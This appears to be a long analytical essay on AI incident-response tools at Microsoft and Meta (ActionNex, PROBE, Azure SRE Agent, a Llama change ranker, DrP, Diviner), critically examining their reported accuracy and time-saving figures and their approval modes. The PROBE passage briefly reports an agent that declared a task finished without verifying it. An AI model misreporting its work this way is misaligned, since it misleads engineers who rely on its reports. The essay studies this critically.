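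### ActionNex, for the people who manage outages

In a large outage, hundreds of people may respond over several days, with dozens of lines of work running at once, and an outage manager has to keep track of them all. *ActionNex* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that recommends what to do next based on the manager's role and the stage of the outage. Its recommendations can cover mitigation, communicating with customers, bringing in another team or checking that a service has recovered.

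ActionNex reads the outage record, alerts, chat messages and transcripts of the responders' conference call, and uses GPT-5.2 to reduce them to "critical events". These are changes that matter for the next decision, such as a confirmed cause or a recovered dependency.

It then compares the current situation with three kinds of memory. The first holds what has already happened in this outage, so that ActionNex doesn't recommend a step someone has just taken. The second holds past outages, including which actions worked and which failed. The third and most important holds general rules from written procedures and earlier outages. Each rule consists of a situation, the context in which the rule applies (such as the stage of the outage) and an action. Experts can read and correct the rules because they are plain text.

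In one outage, storage equipment had shut itself down because of overheating. At 04:19, people on the conference call reported that cooling was back and temperatures were stabilising. At 04:22, ActionNex sensibly recommended powering the equipment up in a controlled sequence. The record shows that responders began a staged recovery 15 minutes later, at 04:37. However, the same entry shows that they had finished planning the sequence, so they were probably working on it before ActionNex recommended it.

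### Seventy-one in a hundred, and fifty-three in a hundred

To test ActionNex, Lin and colleagues replayed eight real Azure outages. Human investigators identified 447 actions in the outage records without looking at the tool's output. ActionNex made 361 recommendations, and each counted as correct if it matched an action in the period that followed.

The researchers report that 71.4% of ActionNex's recommendations matched an action (precision) and that ActionNex recommended 52.8% of the actions (recall). Recall was 54.8% when they kept only actions that Microsoft's written procedures supported.

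| | Matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|
| Of every 100 recommendations | 71 | 29 |
| Of every 100 needed actions | 53 to 55 | 45 to 47 |

An outage manager who relied on ActionNex alone would therefore have missed nearly half of the actions and had to reject, or at least think about, more than a quarter of its recommendations.

The "needed" actions are the ones that appear in the records, and responders may have discussed some of them without carrying them out. A recommendation without a match could also have been a good idea that nobody had. Lin and colleagues, who developed the tool, reviewed these recommendations and judged most of them reasonable. If "most" means at least 15 of the 29, then by their judgement at least 86 of every 100 recommendations were reasonable.

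GPT-5.2 wrote the recommendations, and a version of the same model with more time to reason decided whether they agreed with the recorded actions. The grading may have been biased toward phrasing that resembled the model's own. The study doesn't compare the model's decisions with those of human graders.

It is also unclear whether the headline scores include outages that ActionNex had already learned from. Lin and colleagues used five of the eight outages to build its memory and kept three for evaluation, but they present the scores as results on all eight. If the scores include the first five, ActionNex was partly recommending actions it had learned from the same outages. If they cover only the other three, a single unusual outage could change them a lot.

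ActionNex's usefulness probably also depends on when it is right. Its recall was lowest at the start of an outage, when managers are most likely to want help. As more information came in, recall rose and precision fell.

### Treating what people did as feedback

Microsoft has also piloted ActionNex in production. Lin and colleagues report positive early feedback, but they don't say how many managers used it, for how long, or what the managers said. They say they still need to measure its effect on time to mitigate. During the pilot, people chose and carried out every action, but the researchers intend ActionNex to eventually execute actions itself.

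ActionNex learns from what managers do instead of asking them to rate each recommendation. If people carry out a recommended action, the system treats this as a sign that the recommendation was good. Nobody has to fill in a form during an outage, and even managers who would never press a feedback button provide data. Because acting on a recommendation takes effort, it may also be a more reliable signal than a polite rating afterwards.

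The trouble is that people do things for many reasons. A manager who had already decided to restart a service will restart it whether or not ActionNex recommends it, and the tool will count this as an endorsement. A manager who sees an excellent suggestion but has three more urgent things to do will ignore it, and the tool will count this as a rejection. Suppose ActionNex made 100 recommendations during an outage, and someone could find out what happened to each:

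| What happened | Recommendations | How the tool counts it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager was going to do it anyway | 55 | Success |
| The manager did it because of the recommendation | 15 | Success |
| It was a good idea, but nobody had time | 20 | Failure |
| It was a bad idea, and the manager ignored it | 10 | Failure |

The success rate is 70% and 90 of the recommendations were good, but the tool changed what people did in only 15 cases. The success rate could be the same whether the tool had changed nothing or was responsible for every action.

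This could affect what ActionNex learns as well as how it scores. A tool that gets credit whenever people do what it recommended will do well by recommending routine steps that managers rarely skip, such as posting the next status update. Suggestions that managers would not have thought of would help most, but they are the least likely to earn credit.

ActionNex could also learn to repeat people's mistakes. YouTube's engineers made their outage worse by using the load-shedding procedure, but a simple count of executed actions would have recorded that as a success. ActionNex has some protection because it stores whether past actions worked, and experts can review its memory. But when dozens of teams are working at the same time, it will often be hard to tell which action ended the outage and which did nothing.

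The responders in the replay had never seen ActionNex's recommendations, so the 71.4% measures how well ActionNex predicts what people do. It doesn't estimate how often managers would accept its advice, and an execution rate from the pilot would not be comparable with it.

Randomly hiding some recommendations during a pilot would be a better test. If managers took the same actions just as often without seeing the recommendations, the recommendations weren't changing what managers did. Even a short note on why a manager rejected a recommendation would show whether it was a bad idea or came at a busy moment.

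### When the diagnosis itself fails

Accuracy figures also leave out the work that a failed diagnosis creates. Microsoft's incident system now includes agents that gather alerts, information about related services and records of past incidents, then propose a mitigation. In *Debugging the Debuggers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that when such an agent fails to resolve an incident, on-call engineers often review what it did, check the evidence it found, change its instructions and rerun it by hand. The researchers, from Microsoft and two Chinese universities, call this time-consuming but don't measure how long it takes or how often it happens.

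The missing number matters because the time an agent saves depends on how long engineers spend on its failures as well as on its accuracy. Suppose an agent investigates 100 incidents and gets 70 right, saving 20 minutes each time, or 1,400 minutes in total. If engineers spend 15 minutes on each of the 30 failures, they lose 450 minutes, and the agent still saves them 950. If each failure takes 45 minutes, they lose 1,350, and the agent saves them only 50.

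This also changes how to read the earlier result of Roy and colleagues, whose agent often failed without naming a cause. Such a failure doesn't mislead the engineer, but it does waste time if the engineer then spends half an hour trying to make the agent work.

Zhao and colleagues built a tool called PROBE to take over part of this job. It records each step an agent takes, works out where a failed run went wrong and gives the agent specific instructions for a second attempt. In one test, an agent had missed a wrong port number in a service's settings and reported the task finished without checking. PROBE's instructions were to compare the two port numbers, test the connection and submit an answer only once the connection worked.

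Agents had failed 49 tasks on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft test environment with simulated service failures. On a second attempt, they solved 4 of these tasks when told only that they had failed, and 15 when given PROBE's guidance. In a real service, an engineer would have had to take over the 34 tasks that remained unsolved even with guidance. The guidance took a median of just over two minutes to write.

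Repair was often the hardest part. Across three test environments and 257 failed runs, PROBE identified the reason for the failure in 65% of cases, but only 22% of the runs succeeded on the second attempt. Even an engineer who is correctly told why an agent failed may still have to do most of the work.

Zhao and colleagues also connected a prototype of PROBE to a diagnosis agent in Microsoft's incident system. The prototype either attaches a report to the incident for the engineer to read or passes instructions to the agent for another attempt. It does not change how humans approve mitigations. The connection worked, but the researchers did not test the prototype's effect on live incidents. They write that a full deployment should measure whether the reports reduce the time engineers spend inspecting failed runs and whether engineers accept the guidance.

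## Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent on its own services

Microsoft also sells an incident agent, Azure SRE Agent, which investigates problems in systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud and can propose a mitigation or carry one out. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. Microsoft announced the agent at its Build conference and began charging customers for it on 1 September 2025 (Jain, 2025, *Enterprise-Ready and Extensible*). Microsoft's own engineers use it too, on a much larger scale than the research tools.

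Microsoft staff published all the results below, mostly in posts that also promote the product. They rarely explain how incidents and hours were counted, so it helps to check whether the figures are consistent with one another.

### From an alert to a proposed fix

An alert from a monitor or a new ticket can start the agent. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Root Cause Analysis*, the agent then queries logs, metrics and the record of recent software releases, forms several hypotheses, tests each one and reports the cause that fits the evidence.

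In the page's example, a web address that handles orders starts returning errors. The agent's first hypothesis is a recent release, but the last one was three days ago and the errors began 30 minutes ago. The agent finds the database at 98% of its capacity, with queries taking four times as long as normal. One query reads all 2.1 million rows of the orders table because the table has no index, a lookup structure that lets a database find rows without reading every one. The agent recommends adding an index and cites a similar fix from three weeks earlier.

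An engineer can check that chain of evidence, which she couldn't do with GPT-3's suggestions, and the example shows why she should. A missing index explains slow queries, but the index was presumably missing the day before too, and the agent's answer doesn't explain why the errors began 30 minutes ago. Traffic may have jumped, or someone may have deleted the index. Building a new one would also add load to a database that is close to its limit.

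*The Agent that investigates itself* (2026), by a Microsoft employee with the username sanchitmehta, describes how the agent investigated an alert about its own software. The agent runs partly on Anthropic's Claude models, which can reuse text they have already processed if a new request begins in the same way. The alert fired because reuse was falling. The agent found that one model never reused any text, but that model's requests averaged about 180 tokens and reuse needs at least 4,096, so this part of the alert was false. It also found that reuse by a second model had dropped from about 70% to 48% in a week, a real problem that it traced to a single code change that had reordered the text of the requests.

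The agent then submitted two code changes, one to correct the alert and one to restore the original order. The post doesn't mention whether reuse recovered afterwards. Still, this diagnosis is harder than choosing a category of cause, and the agent could make it only because it had access to the source code and change history. Microsoft's teams used to write log queries for the agent in advance because they didn't trust it to write correct ones. According to sanchitmehta, they were right, since models invented table names and searched the wrong databases. GPT-4 had made similar mistakes in the Xpert study. Giving the agent the code that produces the logs made its queries more reliable.

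### Twenty thousand hours, in total or every month

*Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025) gave the first total for Microsoft's internal use. Four months later, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) gave a monthly rate. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) then reported nine months of results, and *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (Microsoft, 2026) has the most recent figures.

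| Date and source | Hours saved | Incidents | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025, vyomnagrani | Over 20,000 in total | Not given | Microsoft product teams |
| 10 March 2026, Jain | Over 20,000 every month | Over 35,000 mitigated | Over 1,300 agents |
| 5 April 2026, AbdulAziz | Over 50,000 in nine months | Over 35,000 handled autonomously | Not given |
| 25 August 2026, Microsoft | Not given | Over 1.5 million processed, up to 50% resolved without a person | Over 3,000 services |

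Taken literally, March's rate doesn't fit April's total. Nine months at 20,000 hours would be 180,000, more than three times what AbdulAziz reported.

Growth could explain part of the gap, because the agent presumably saved little time in its first months. But the total had already passed 20,000 hours in November, so two months at March's rate would have brought it to 60,000 by April. It actually rose by about 30,000 in four and a half months, or less than 7,000 a month. If Jain and AbdulAziz were counting the same thing, "every month" can describe little more than one recent month.

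AbdulAziz and Jain may have counted different things. AbdulAziz attributes the savings to less manual investigation and response, while Jain's figure could include other work the agent does, such as scheduled checks and reports. Someone may also have mistaken November's total for a monthly rate, since the two numbers are identical. The 50,000 figure is safer to cite because it covers a stated period.

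April's figures come to about 1.4 hours saved per incident, which is believable for an investigation. But it's unclear whether anyone measured the hours or multiplied the number of incidents by an assumed saving, and whether anyone subtracted the time engineers spent checking the agent's work.

The incident count stayed at 35,000 between March and April, but the description changed from "mitigated" to "handled autonomously", which could include incidents that the agent diagnosed and left for an engineer to mitigate. The count is also small relative to the agent's workload. According to sanchitmehta, the agent was handling about ten thousand investigation threads a week by March, and at that rate it would reach 35,000 in less than a month.

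August's figures are much larger. If the agent had resolved half of the 1.5 million incidents, its total would have risen from 35,000 to 750,000 in the twenty weeks after AbdulAziz's post. It would have had to resolve about 35,000 incidents a week, as many each week as it had resolved in the previous nine months.

More likely, "up to 50%" describes the best teams. In March, sanchitmehta wrote that the agent could investigate and mitigate roughly half of incidents "for many internal teams", which suggests that other teams had lower rates. The share across all 1.5 million could be far below half. "Processed" could also include tickets the agent only read or sorted.

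Some of the tickets may not have involved a failure. AbdulAziz quotes an engineer who praises the agent for handling quota requests, in which customers ask for a higher usage limit. If Microsoft counts these as incidents, the totals include routine paperwork. Automating it may save a lot of time, but is little evidence of the agent's ability to diagnose a fault.

Microsoft probably has the data to clear this up. According to vyomnagrani, the product's dashboard separately counts the incidents the agent reviewed, assisted with and mitigated, and those waiting for a person. The same four counts for Microsoft's own services would be more informative than any of the totals.

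### Eighty-nine per cent positive

AbdulAziz reports that engineers at Azure Container Apps, a service that runs customers' applications, gave "overwhelmingly positive (89%)" responses to the agent's root-cause reports, "covering over 90% of incidents". It isn't clear whether engineers responded to reports on more than 90% of incidents, or the agent wrote reports for that many and engineers responded to only a few.

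An 89% approval rate would mean much less if engineers rated only a few of the reports. If the agent wrote reports on 900 of 1,000 incidents and engineers rated all 900, 89% approval would mean 801 approved reports. If they rated only 100, it would mean 89 approved reports and 800 unrated ones. Customers rate the agent with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If Container Apps collected its responses the same way, many engineers probably didn't press either.

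The 89% positive response rate is closer to a usefulness rating than a measure of accuracy, because engineers might give a thumbs-up for useful clues as well as for a correct diagnosis. The engineer quoted by AbdulAziz says that in quite a few customer-reported incidents the agent "was spot on", gave the right cause or provided useful clues.

Even as a usefulness rating, this figure is much better than the 41% of ratings that were four or five in the GPT-3 interviews. The agent had far more information, so some improvement is expected. It's hard to say how much of the gap is real without knowing how many engineers responded and what they were asked.

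Container Apps may also be a favourable case. The agent comes with built-in runbooks for the services run by that team and by Azure App Service, the other team whose results AbdulAziz singles out. Microsoft's developers found that the agent did better on the kinds of incident for which engineers had prepared heavily, with custom response plans, specialised agents for known failures and ready-made log queries. According to sanchitmehta, the scores reflected this preparation more than the agent's reasoning, and on anything new the agent "had nowhere to start".

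### How often the diagnosis is wrong

The closest thing to an error rate is Microsoft's "Intent Met" score, which sanchitmehta defines as whether the investigation addressed the actual root cause, in the on-call engineer's judgement. On novel incidents, the score rose from 45% to 75% after the developers gave the agent source code, runbooks and notes as files that it could search on its own.

Even after the change, the agent missed the cause in a quarter of novel incidents. The share of misleading diagnoses could be lower, because the misses include investigations that ended without an answer. It could be higher if engineers credited reports that only mentioned the right area.

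The score is given without the number of incidents, so it is hard to judge how much weight the improvement deserves. If there were 20 incidents before and 20 after, the agent would have gone from 9 successes to 15, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in either direction about one time in ten. With 200 in each group, chance would be very unlikely to produce the same percentage improvement. The developers may also have changed other things at the same time, such as the underlying model.

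Each week, engineers read about fifty of the agent's ten thousand threads, or one in 200, and corrected the instructions or tools behind them. They chose from the lower-scored threads, which is sensible, but a confident wrong diagnosis could score well and never reach a reviewer. Microsoft's *Review agent insights in Azure SRE Agent* explains that the agent also evaluates its own work after each investigation. This may help an engineer see what the agent did, but an agent that has reached a wrong diagnosis is poorly suited to catching the error.

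The agent's memory can also cause errors. It keeps notes on each service's known failures and how to investigate them, and sanchitmehta acknowledges that these notes can become misleading when a service changes. The developers rely on dates and on marking notes as out of date, but have no general solution yet. When the agent cites an earlier incident, engineers should check whether the service still works the same way.

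In an earlier post, *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent*, sanchitmehta (2025) wrote that newer models and better instructions improved offline test results but didn't bring the reliability the developers wanted in production. This is a reason for caution about the backtests of Microsoft's other tools, including ActionNex.

### Three minutes against 40.5 hours

Azure App Service hosts customers' websites. AbdulAziz writes that its team has cut its time to mitigate live-site incidents, Microsoft's term for failures in a running service, to 3 minutes, compared with an average of 40.5 hours when people worked alone.

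The 3 minutes is probably either the median or the time for incidents that the agent mitigated by itself. It is almost certainly not the average of all App Service incidents, which would require the service to have almost no long incidents, since a single 50-hour incident adds 3 minutes to the average of a thousand. If the figure covers only incidents that the agent mitigated by itself, the comparison is between incidents that suit an agent and everything that people used to handle, and much of the difference could come from selection.

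An average of 40.5 hours also doesn't mean that an engineer typically needed 40.5 hours. Here is one set of 100 incidents with that average:

| Incidents | Time to mitigate each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 hour | 95 hours |
| 5 | 791 hours (33 days) | 3,955 hours |
| 100 | 40.5 hours on average | 4,050 hours |

The typical incident in this set lasts an hour, but five tickets that stayed open for a month raise the average. They may have stayed open because the problem was minor or because nobody recorded the mitigation when it happened. An agent that handled only the other 95 incidents, in 3 minutes each, would save 57 minutes per incident. That twentyfold improvement would still be impressive, but it is smaller than the average would suggest.

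Some tickets also stay open when there is nothing to fix, as in nearly half of the severe incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. An agent could greatly shorten the recorded time in such cases by noticing the recovery and updating the ticket at once, while people might not update it until after the weekend. The average would fall by many hours, but customers would not get their service back any sooner.

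The 40.5 hours can't be working time either. If they were, about 1,240 incidents would account for all 50,000 hours that Microsoft says the agent saved in nine months, and App Service alone could well have had that many. An engineer may spend only twenty minutes on a ticket that is open for two days.

App Service also isn't a neutral customer. One of its directors of programme management wrote Microsoft's August announcement, which advertises a trial of the agent. The team may know the agent unusually well, and it has a reason to publicise its best result. The announcement also relays a claim by InEight, another customer, that it cut investigation time by 80%, but Microsoft selected and published that figure, so it is not an independent check.

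### Who approves a change

According to Jain's *Expanding the Public Preview of the Azure SRE Agent* (2025), the agent by default never changes anything on Azure without a person's explicit approval. Microsoft's later documentation page, *Run Modes*, describes a more complicated arrangement.

A new agent starts in review mode, where it investigates and proposes an action but waits for someone to press "Approve" before carrying it out. For example, it may propose restarting a slow web application and warn that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Only people with the agent's administrator role can approve, so an on-call engineer without that role needs a colleague who has it.

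In review mode, the agent needs approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure. Unless the team sets extra rules, it can send emails, post in a chat channel or query outside data sources without approval. A wrong diagnosis could therefore reach dozens of colleagues before anyone checks it.

In autonomous mode, the agent acts immediately and reports what it did. *From Toil to Trust* (siddhigupta, 2026) describes this mode as suited to repeatable jobs such as restarting unhealthy services, adding capacity or rolling back a failed release. The team approves types of action in advance, but nobody checks whether an action is right for the particular incident before the agent takes it.

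The defaults are less cautious than Jain's description suggests. Teams write response plans that specify which incidents the agent handles and how, and each plan can have its own mode. New plans default to autonomous mode. The agent's general setting, which starts as review, applies only if a plan has no mode. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, so a team that accepts the default in a plan for those incidents is going against that advice.

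Permissions are a separate safeguard. Even in autonomous mode, an agent without permission to make a change has to request temporary access from a person. A team can therefore leave a plan in autonomous mode but give the agent read-only access, so that it can't change the service on its own.

Microsoft suggests starting in review mode, watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the kinds of action the team always approves. That may be too short a trial. If one restart in five were a mistake, a team would still see ten good ones in a row about 11% of the time. Engineers may also approve a harmless restart without realising that it is useless.

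In a Microsoft demonstration, a web application failed its health check because public network access to its database server was off. The agent's fix was to turn public access back on and add a firewall rule, and the demonstration's summary describes the human part as "just approval clicks". The approver has to know whether access was turned off deliberately, as administrators often do for security. If it was, an engineer who approved the fix without asking would have undone their work.

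That phrase makes it harder to tell which mode the internal figures describe. "Resolved autonomously without human intervention", in the August announcement, implies that the agent acted without anyone approving the particular change. But AbdulAziz writes that Microsoft's teams use the agent at several levels of autonomy, from help with investigations to proposed fixes, with human approval checks, and he doesn't say how many of the 35,000 incidents were handled at each level. The incidents counted as "handled autonomously" may include some in which an engineer approved the change.

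The 3 minutes at App Service were probably achieved in autonomous mode, at least for most incidents. In review mode, an administrator would have to notice the request, read the evidence and decide within that time. An administrator could do that during a working day, but hardly at 3 a.m. without approving the request almost blindly.

Microsoft has since added a more restricted way to use the agent, in preview for Container Apps customers. According to an announcement from the company's Ignite conference in 2026, posted on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page, the agent in this mode asks permission before it reads anything, works with the customer's own access rights and can only propose fixes. Another post on the page says that teams are usually comfortable with the agent reading their logs but more cautious about letting it act on their servers, so they typically start by letting it investigate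 and recommend while their own engineers make the changes.

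## Meta, 2024: a model that ranks suspect code changes

Meta (2023) attributed more than half of its most critical incidents of 2022 to code changes and new configuration settings. An engineer can often end such an incident by undoing the change, but she has to find it first. In 2024 the company described a tool for finding it, which gives the engineer a list of five recent code changes that may have caused the problem. Microsoft's tools instead suggest a category of cause, a query or a next step.

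The search is hard because Meta keeps its web code in a single shared repository that many teams change all the time. When an investigation opens, the engineer may have thousands of recent changes to consider and may not yet know which systems have a problem.

Meta already had a ranking system that used machine learning but no language model. It scored each change on how well its text matched the alert, how close in time the two were, and who was on call. On average it filtered out 80% of the irrelevant changes. If 2,000 irrelevant changes had gone out recently, about 400 would remain, so the engineer still depended heavily on the order of the list.

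### From thousands of changes to five

The 2024 tool first uses rules to filter code changes. The rules keep a change if, for example, it touches code or directories belonging to the teams involved, or if the failing system uses the changed code when it runs. According to Meta, they cut thousands of changes to a few hundred "without significant reduction in accuracy". Meta didn't publish how often the rules discard the change that caused the incident, in which case the language model can't identify it.

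The model is Llama 2, in the version with 7 billion parameters, which makes it far smaller than the largest GPT-3 models in Microsoft's interviews. It can't read several hundred changes at once, so Meta has it hold a kind of election. Each prompt contains at most 20 changes and asks for the five most likely culprits. The winners go into new prompts until only five are left. With 300 changes, this takes three rounds:

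| Round | Changes going in | Prompts | Changes coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 5 |

The whole election takes 20 prompts. Meta tried other ways of ranking and found this one the most effective, but it didn't publish the comparison.

Every prompt in this election sends five changes forward, however weak they are. If six strong suspects land in the same prompt, one is eliminated, while a prompt of 20 harmless changes still advances five. The true cause also has to survive all three rounds. If the rules never dropped it and it had a 75% chance in each round, it would reach the final list 42% of the time, which happens to be the accuracy Meta reports.

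### What the model learned from

Meta's developers first continued the model's general training on approved internal wikis, question-and-answer pages and code. They then fine-tuned it on about 5,000 examples from past investigations whose cause was known. Each example contained what engineers knew when the investigation began, such as the title and the observed impact, and between 2 and 20 changes that the rules had let through, including the one that caused the incident.

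The developers also had to teach the model to produce a ranked list. They scored each change by the probability the model gave to naming it as the culprit. They sorted the changes by score, with the true cause at the top, and added these lists to the training examples. Then they fine-tuned the model again. Meta credits fine-tuning with the largest part of the tool's accuracy.

This task is easier than the one Microsoft's researchers gave GPT-3. GPT-3 also had little more than a title and a summary, but it had to write the cause from scratch, while Llama only has to pick the candidate change that fits the description.

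Every training example Meta describes contains the culprit, but most prompts in a real election don't, and this difference may matter. In the election with 300 changes, the culprit can appear in only one prompt per round, so in at least 17 of the 20 prompts the model has to pick five suspects from a group of innocent changes.

### Forty-two in a hundred

In Meta's backtest, the true cause was among the five suggested changes in 42% of investigations. Picking five out of 300 changes at random would find it less than 2% of the time.

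The 42% is the share of investigations in which the tool's list of five suggested changes includes one that caused the incident. If each incident had a single cause, 100 investigations would produce 500 suggestions, of which 42, or about one in twelve, would be correct. In the other 58 investigations, none of the five changes caused the incident. If ruling out a change takes ten minutes, an engineer would spend 50 minutes checking such a list without finding the cause.

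The order of the list could help a lot, but Meta didn't publish how often the top suggestion was right. It would be right about 8% of the time if the order carried no information, and 42% of the time if the culprit always came first when it was on the list. Ghosh and colleagues report that Diviner, Meta's agent of 2026, found the exact cause in 40% of incidents caused by code releases or defects. Diviner's test was harder, though, because it had to settle on a diagnosis rather than put the culprit somewhere in a list of five.

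Meta also didn't report the number of investigations in the backtest. With 100 investigations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 52%, and with 1,000, from about 39% to 45%. It is unclear whether the test investigations were all more recent than the training material. If the internal wikis and question-and-answer pages used for training discussed any of the incidents in the test, the model's score would be too high.

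The result covers only investigations related to the web repository. It probably also leaves out incidents that no code change caused, since every training example included the change that caused the incident, and the backtest may have used the same kind of investigation. In live use, an engineer doesn't know at the start whether the cause is a bad code change, a broken network cable or a sudden rush of traffic, and any list of five code changes is wrong if the cause is a broken cable.

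Meta writes that it has successfully used AI systems in its internal tools to introduce engineers to an investigation and to isolate root causes, so engineers evidently had access to something like this tool. But it doesn't report an acceptance rate for the suggestions or estimate the time they saved.

### Showing fewer answers, and answers people can check

Meta acknowledges that the tool may suggest wrong causes and mislead engineers, and it describes two safeguards.

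One is that responders must be able to reproduce a result for themselves. This is fairly practical for a code change. An engineer can read it, look up when it went live and check whether the errors started soon afterwards. The timing is weak evidence, though, because several unrelated changes will have gone live at about the same time in a repository this busy. Undoing the change is a stronger test, but it alters a running system and can still be inconclusive. Ghosh and colleagues describe incidents at Meta in which undoing a suspicious change did not restore the service, which suggested that something else was wrong as well.

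The other safeguard is to show no list when the tool's confidence is low. Meta calls this "sacrificing reach in favor of precision", meaning that the tool makes recommendations for fewer incidents but is right more often when it does. This works only if the tool tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and Meta published no evidence of that. It also didn't publish the confidence threshold or the share of investigations in which engineers see no list.

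Without those numbers, people outside the company can't tell how accurate the displayed lists are. If the 42% counts every investigation in the backtest, the lists engineers see would be right more often than that, but engineers would see them only in some investigations. If it counts only the investigations where the tool was confident, the tool would help with less than 42% of all investigations.

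Meta had practical reasons to accept the loss of coverage. According to Mitra's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026), Meta's engineers quickly learned to ignore an early version of a later agent because it sounded confident when its evidence was incomplete.

Meta also built a tool, DRS, to catch bad code changes before they go live (Meta, 2025). DRS is also a fine-tuned Llama model. It gives each change a risk score and highlights the risky parts. Meta says this has helped it eliminate major code freezes, periods when developers may not release changes. The 42% doesn't measure how well DRS works, because DRS has to judge a change without an incident to match it to.

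### DrP, which automates runbooks

Engineers at Meta already had an automated tool called DrP before anyone fine-tuned Llama for this work. Teams write their runbooks as programs, which Meta calls analyzers. When an alert fires, DrP runs the team's analyzer and posts the findings on the alert page, usually within a few minutes.

When a service starts returning more errors, its analyzer can check whether the errors come from one region, whether only some kinds of request fail, and whether another service it relies on is having problems. For the last check, it runs the other service's analyzer, which may run others in turn. An engineer who doesn't know the other service can then use its owners' knowledge without contacting them.

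The analyzers use statistics and some machine learning, including models that rank code and configuration changes, similar to Meta's older system. They don't use a language model. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model features as work in progress, and Meta says it wants to make the platform "AI-native".

More than 300 teams use DrP. They have written over 2,000 analyzers, which run about 50,000 times a day. The number of runs is a poor measure of how many engineers got help, because most runs presumably start automatically. DrP processes about 250,000 alerts in 30 days, or roughly 8,300 a day, and about 450 people a week open its separate interface. Nobody reports how many of the findings anyone read.

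Engineers can write a simple analyzer within a day and a complex one in a few days, but a team usually needs a few months before its analyzers cover all its investigations. The team then has to update them as its service changes. A language model might reduce this work, and Meta gives easier set-up as one reason for adding generative AI.

### Where the 20 to 80% comes from

Meta says DrP has cut the average time to resolve incidents by 20 to 80%. The two ends of that range come from different comparisons, and at least one team saved much less than 20%.

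The 20% is a company-wide average. Somani and colleagues used more than a year of formally reviewed incidents to compare the time from detection to resolution when engineers used DrP and when they didn't. Review committees had checked the recorded times, so these times are probably more reliable than those in ordinary tickets.

The comparison is still observational. Somani and colleagues argue that restricting it to reviewed incidents keeps the two groups similar in complexity, but a review mostly shows that an incident was serious, not how long it would take to fix. Analyzers, like troubleshooting guides, also tend to cover failures that teams have seen before. The researchers found the same pattern over several years, but repeating a comparison doesn't remove a bias that is present every time.

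Meta may also have put some incidents in the wrong group. The review of each incident records which tools engineers used to resolve it. If people tend to mention DrP when it helped and forget it when it found nothing, its failures end up in the group without DrP. Somani and colleagues don't say whether they checked the reviews against DrP's own logs.

The larger savings come from eight teams, which the researchers compared before and after they adopted DrP. The reductions below follow from the published hours:

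| Team | Analyzers | Hours to resolve, before | Hours to resolve, after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 772 | 139 | 82% |
| 2 | 92 | 614 | 154 | 75% |
| 3 | 66 | 622 | 97 | 84% |
| 4 | 48 | 488 | 154 | 68% |
| 5 | 39 | 329 | 139 | 58% |
| 6 | 29 | 108 | 29 | 73% |
| 7 | 23 | 44 | 28 | 36% |
| 8 | 12 | 287 | 267 | 7% |

Somani and colleagues report a 56.1% reduction for team 7, which is the saving of about 16 hours divided by the time after adoption. Dividing by the time before adoption gives the correct figure, 36%.

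They also write that teams with at least ten analyzers cut their time to resolve by 50 to 80%. All eight teams have at least ten, but teams 7 and 8 cut theirs by less than 50%. In the table, teams with more analyzers do generally save more time, but a team that writes 136 analyzers has probably also put a lot of work into its alerts, data and staffing.

Comparing a team with its own past controls for lasting differences between teams, but not for changes over time. A team is most likely to invest in new tools after an unusually bad stretch, and the next stretch will tend to be better whatever the team does. Somani and colleagues don't explain how they chose these eight teams out of more than 300.

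Before Team 1 adopted DrP, it took an average of 772 hours, or 32 days, to resolve an incident. Like the 40.5 hours at Azure App Service, this average probably includes long repairs or tickets that stayed open. Faster diagnosis can't easily explain a saving of 26 days. In one of the paper's case studies, DrP cut the median time to find a misbehaving machine-learning model from 3 hours to 30 minutes. That is a very good result, but it saves only two and a half hours.

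Some of the remaining saving may come from shorter waits. Meta (2023) wrote that engineers faced dozens to hundreds of incidents per shift rotation, left many uninvestigated and often depended on a few experts. An analyzer that examines every alert could prompt work on a neglected ticket. If so, much of the saving comes from having the problem examined at all, and a simple script may do that as well as a language model.

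Meta's 2023 account also said that using the same family of tools was "correlated with" a fall of about 50% in the time to recover from critical alerts. Two years later, Somani and colleagues' figure for reviewed incidents was 20%. The tools are unlikely to have become worse in that time, so the choice of incidents and measure probably explains much of the difference.

### Four to twenty times fewer steps

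Somani and colleagues also report that DrP reduces the load on engineers by "4X to 20X". This figure comes from simulated investigations of three problems: errors in a service, failures in a shared pool of computers, and bad input data for a machine-learning model. For each one, they compared the number of steps in the recommended manual procedure with the number needed with DrP.

With DrP there was always one step, reading the results on the alert page, so the saving is just the number of steps in the manual procedure. A 20-step runbook gives "20X" regardless of whether the automated result is right or how long each manual step takes. Any tool that posts a finished answer would get the same score, including a language model that made the answer up.

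Meta originally wanted DrP to automate investigations completely, but gave up on this because analyzers go out of date, the statistical methods raise false alarms and miss real causes, and engineers don't always trust a fully automatic system. DrP now makes recommendations that engineers validate. The step count leaves out this validation, so in practice engineers need more than one step.

On-call engineers rate their satisfaction with DrP above 4 out of 5 on average, and more than 80% of the developers surveyed said it reduced the time to resolve incidents. These are opinions, but they come from people who use the tool on real incidents. Meta has published nothing similar about the Llama ranker.

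Language-model tools at Meta therefore have to beat scripts that already work fairly well. If engineers with a new assistant resolve incidents 20% faster than engineers working by hand, that is no better than what Meta reported for scripts in the same kind of comparison. A more useful test would give every engineer the analyzers' findings and add the model's suggestions in a randomly chosen half of the incidents.

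## Meta, 2026: the Diviner investigation agent

DrP's scripts run steps that engineers set in advance, so they can't run a new query in response to unexpected evidence. Meta's developers built Diviner, a language-model agent, for such cases. It investigates failures in the systems that rank and recommend content. Ghosh and colleagues report that it has worked on several thousand incidents, including several hundred severe ones. Alerts also start several thousand investigations a month, and some of those alerts never become incidents.

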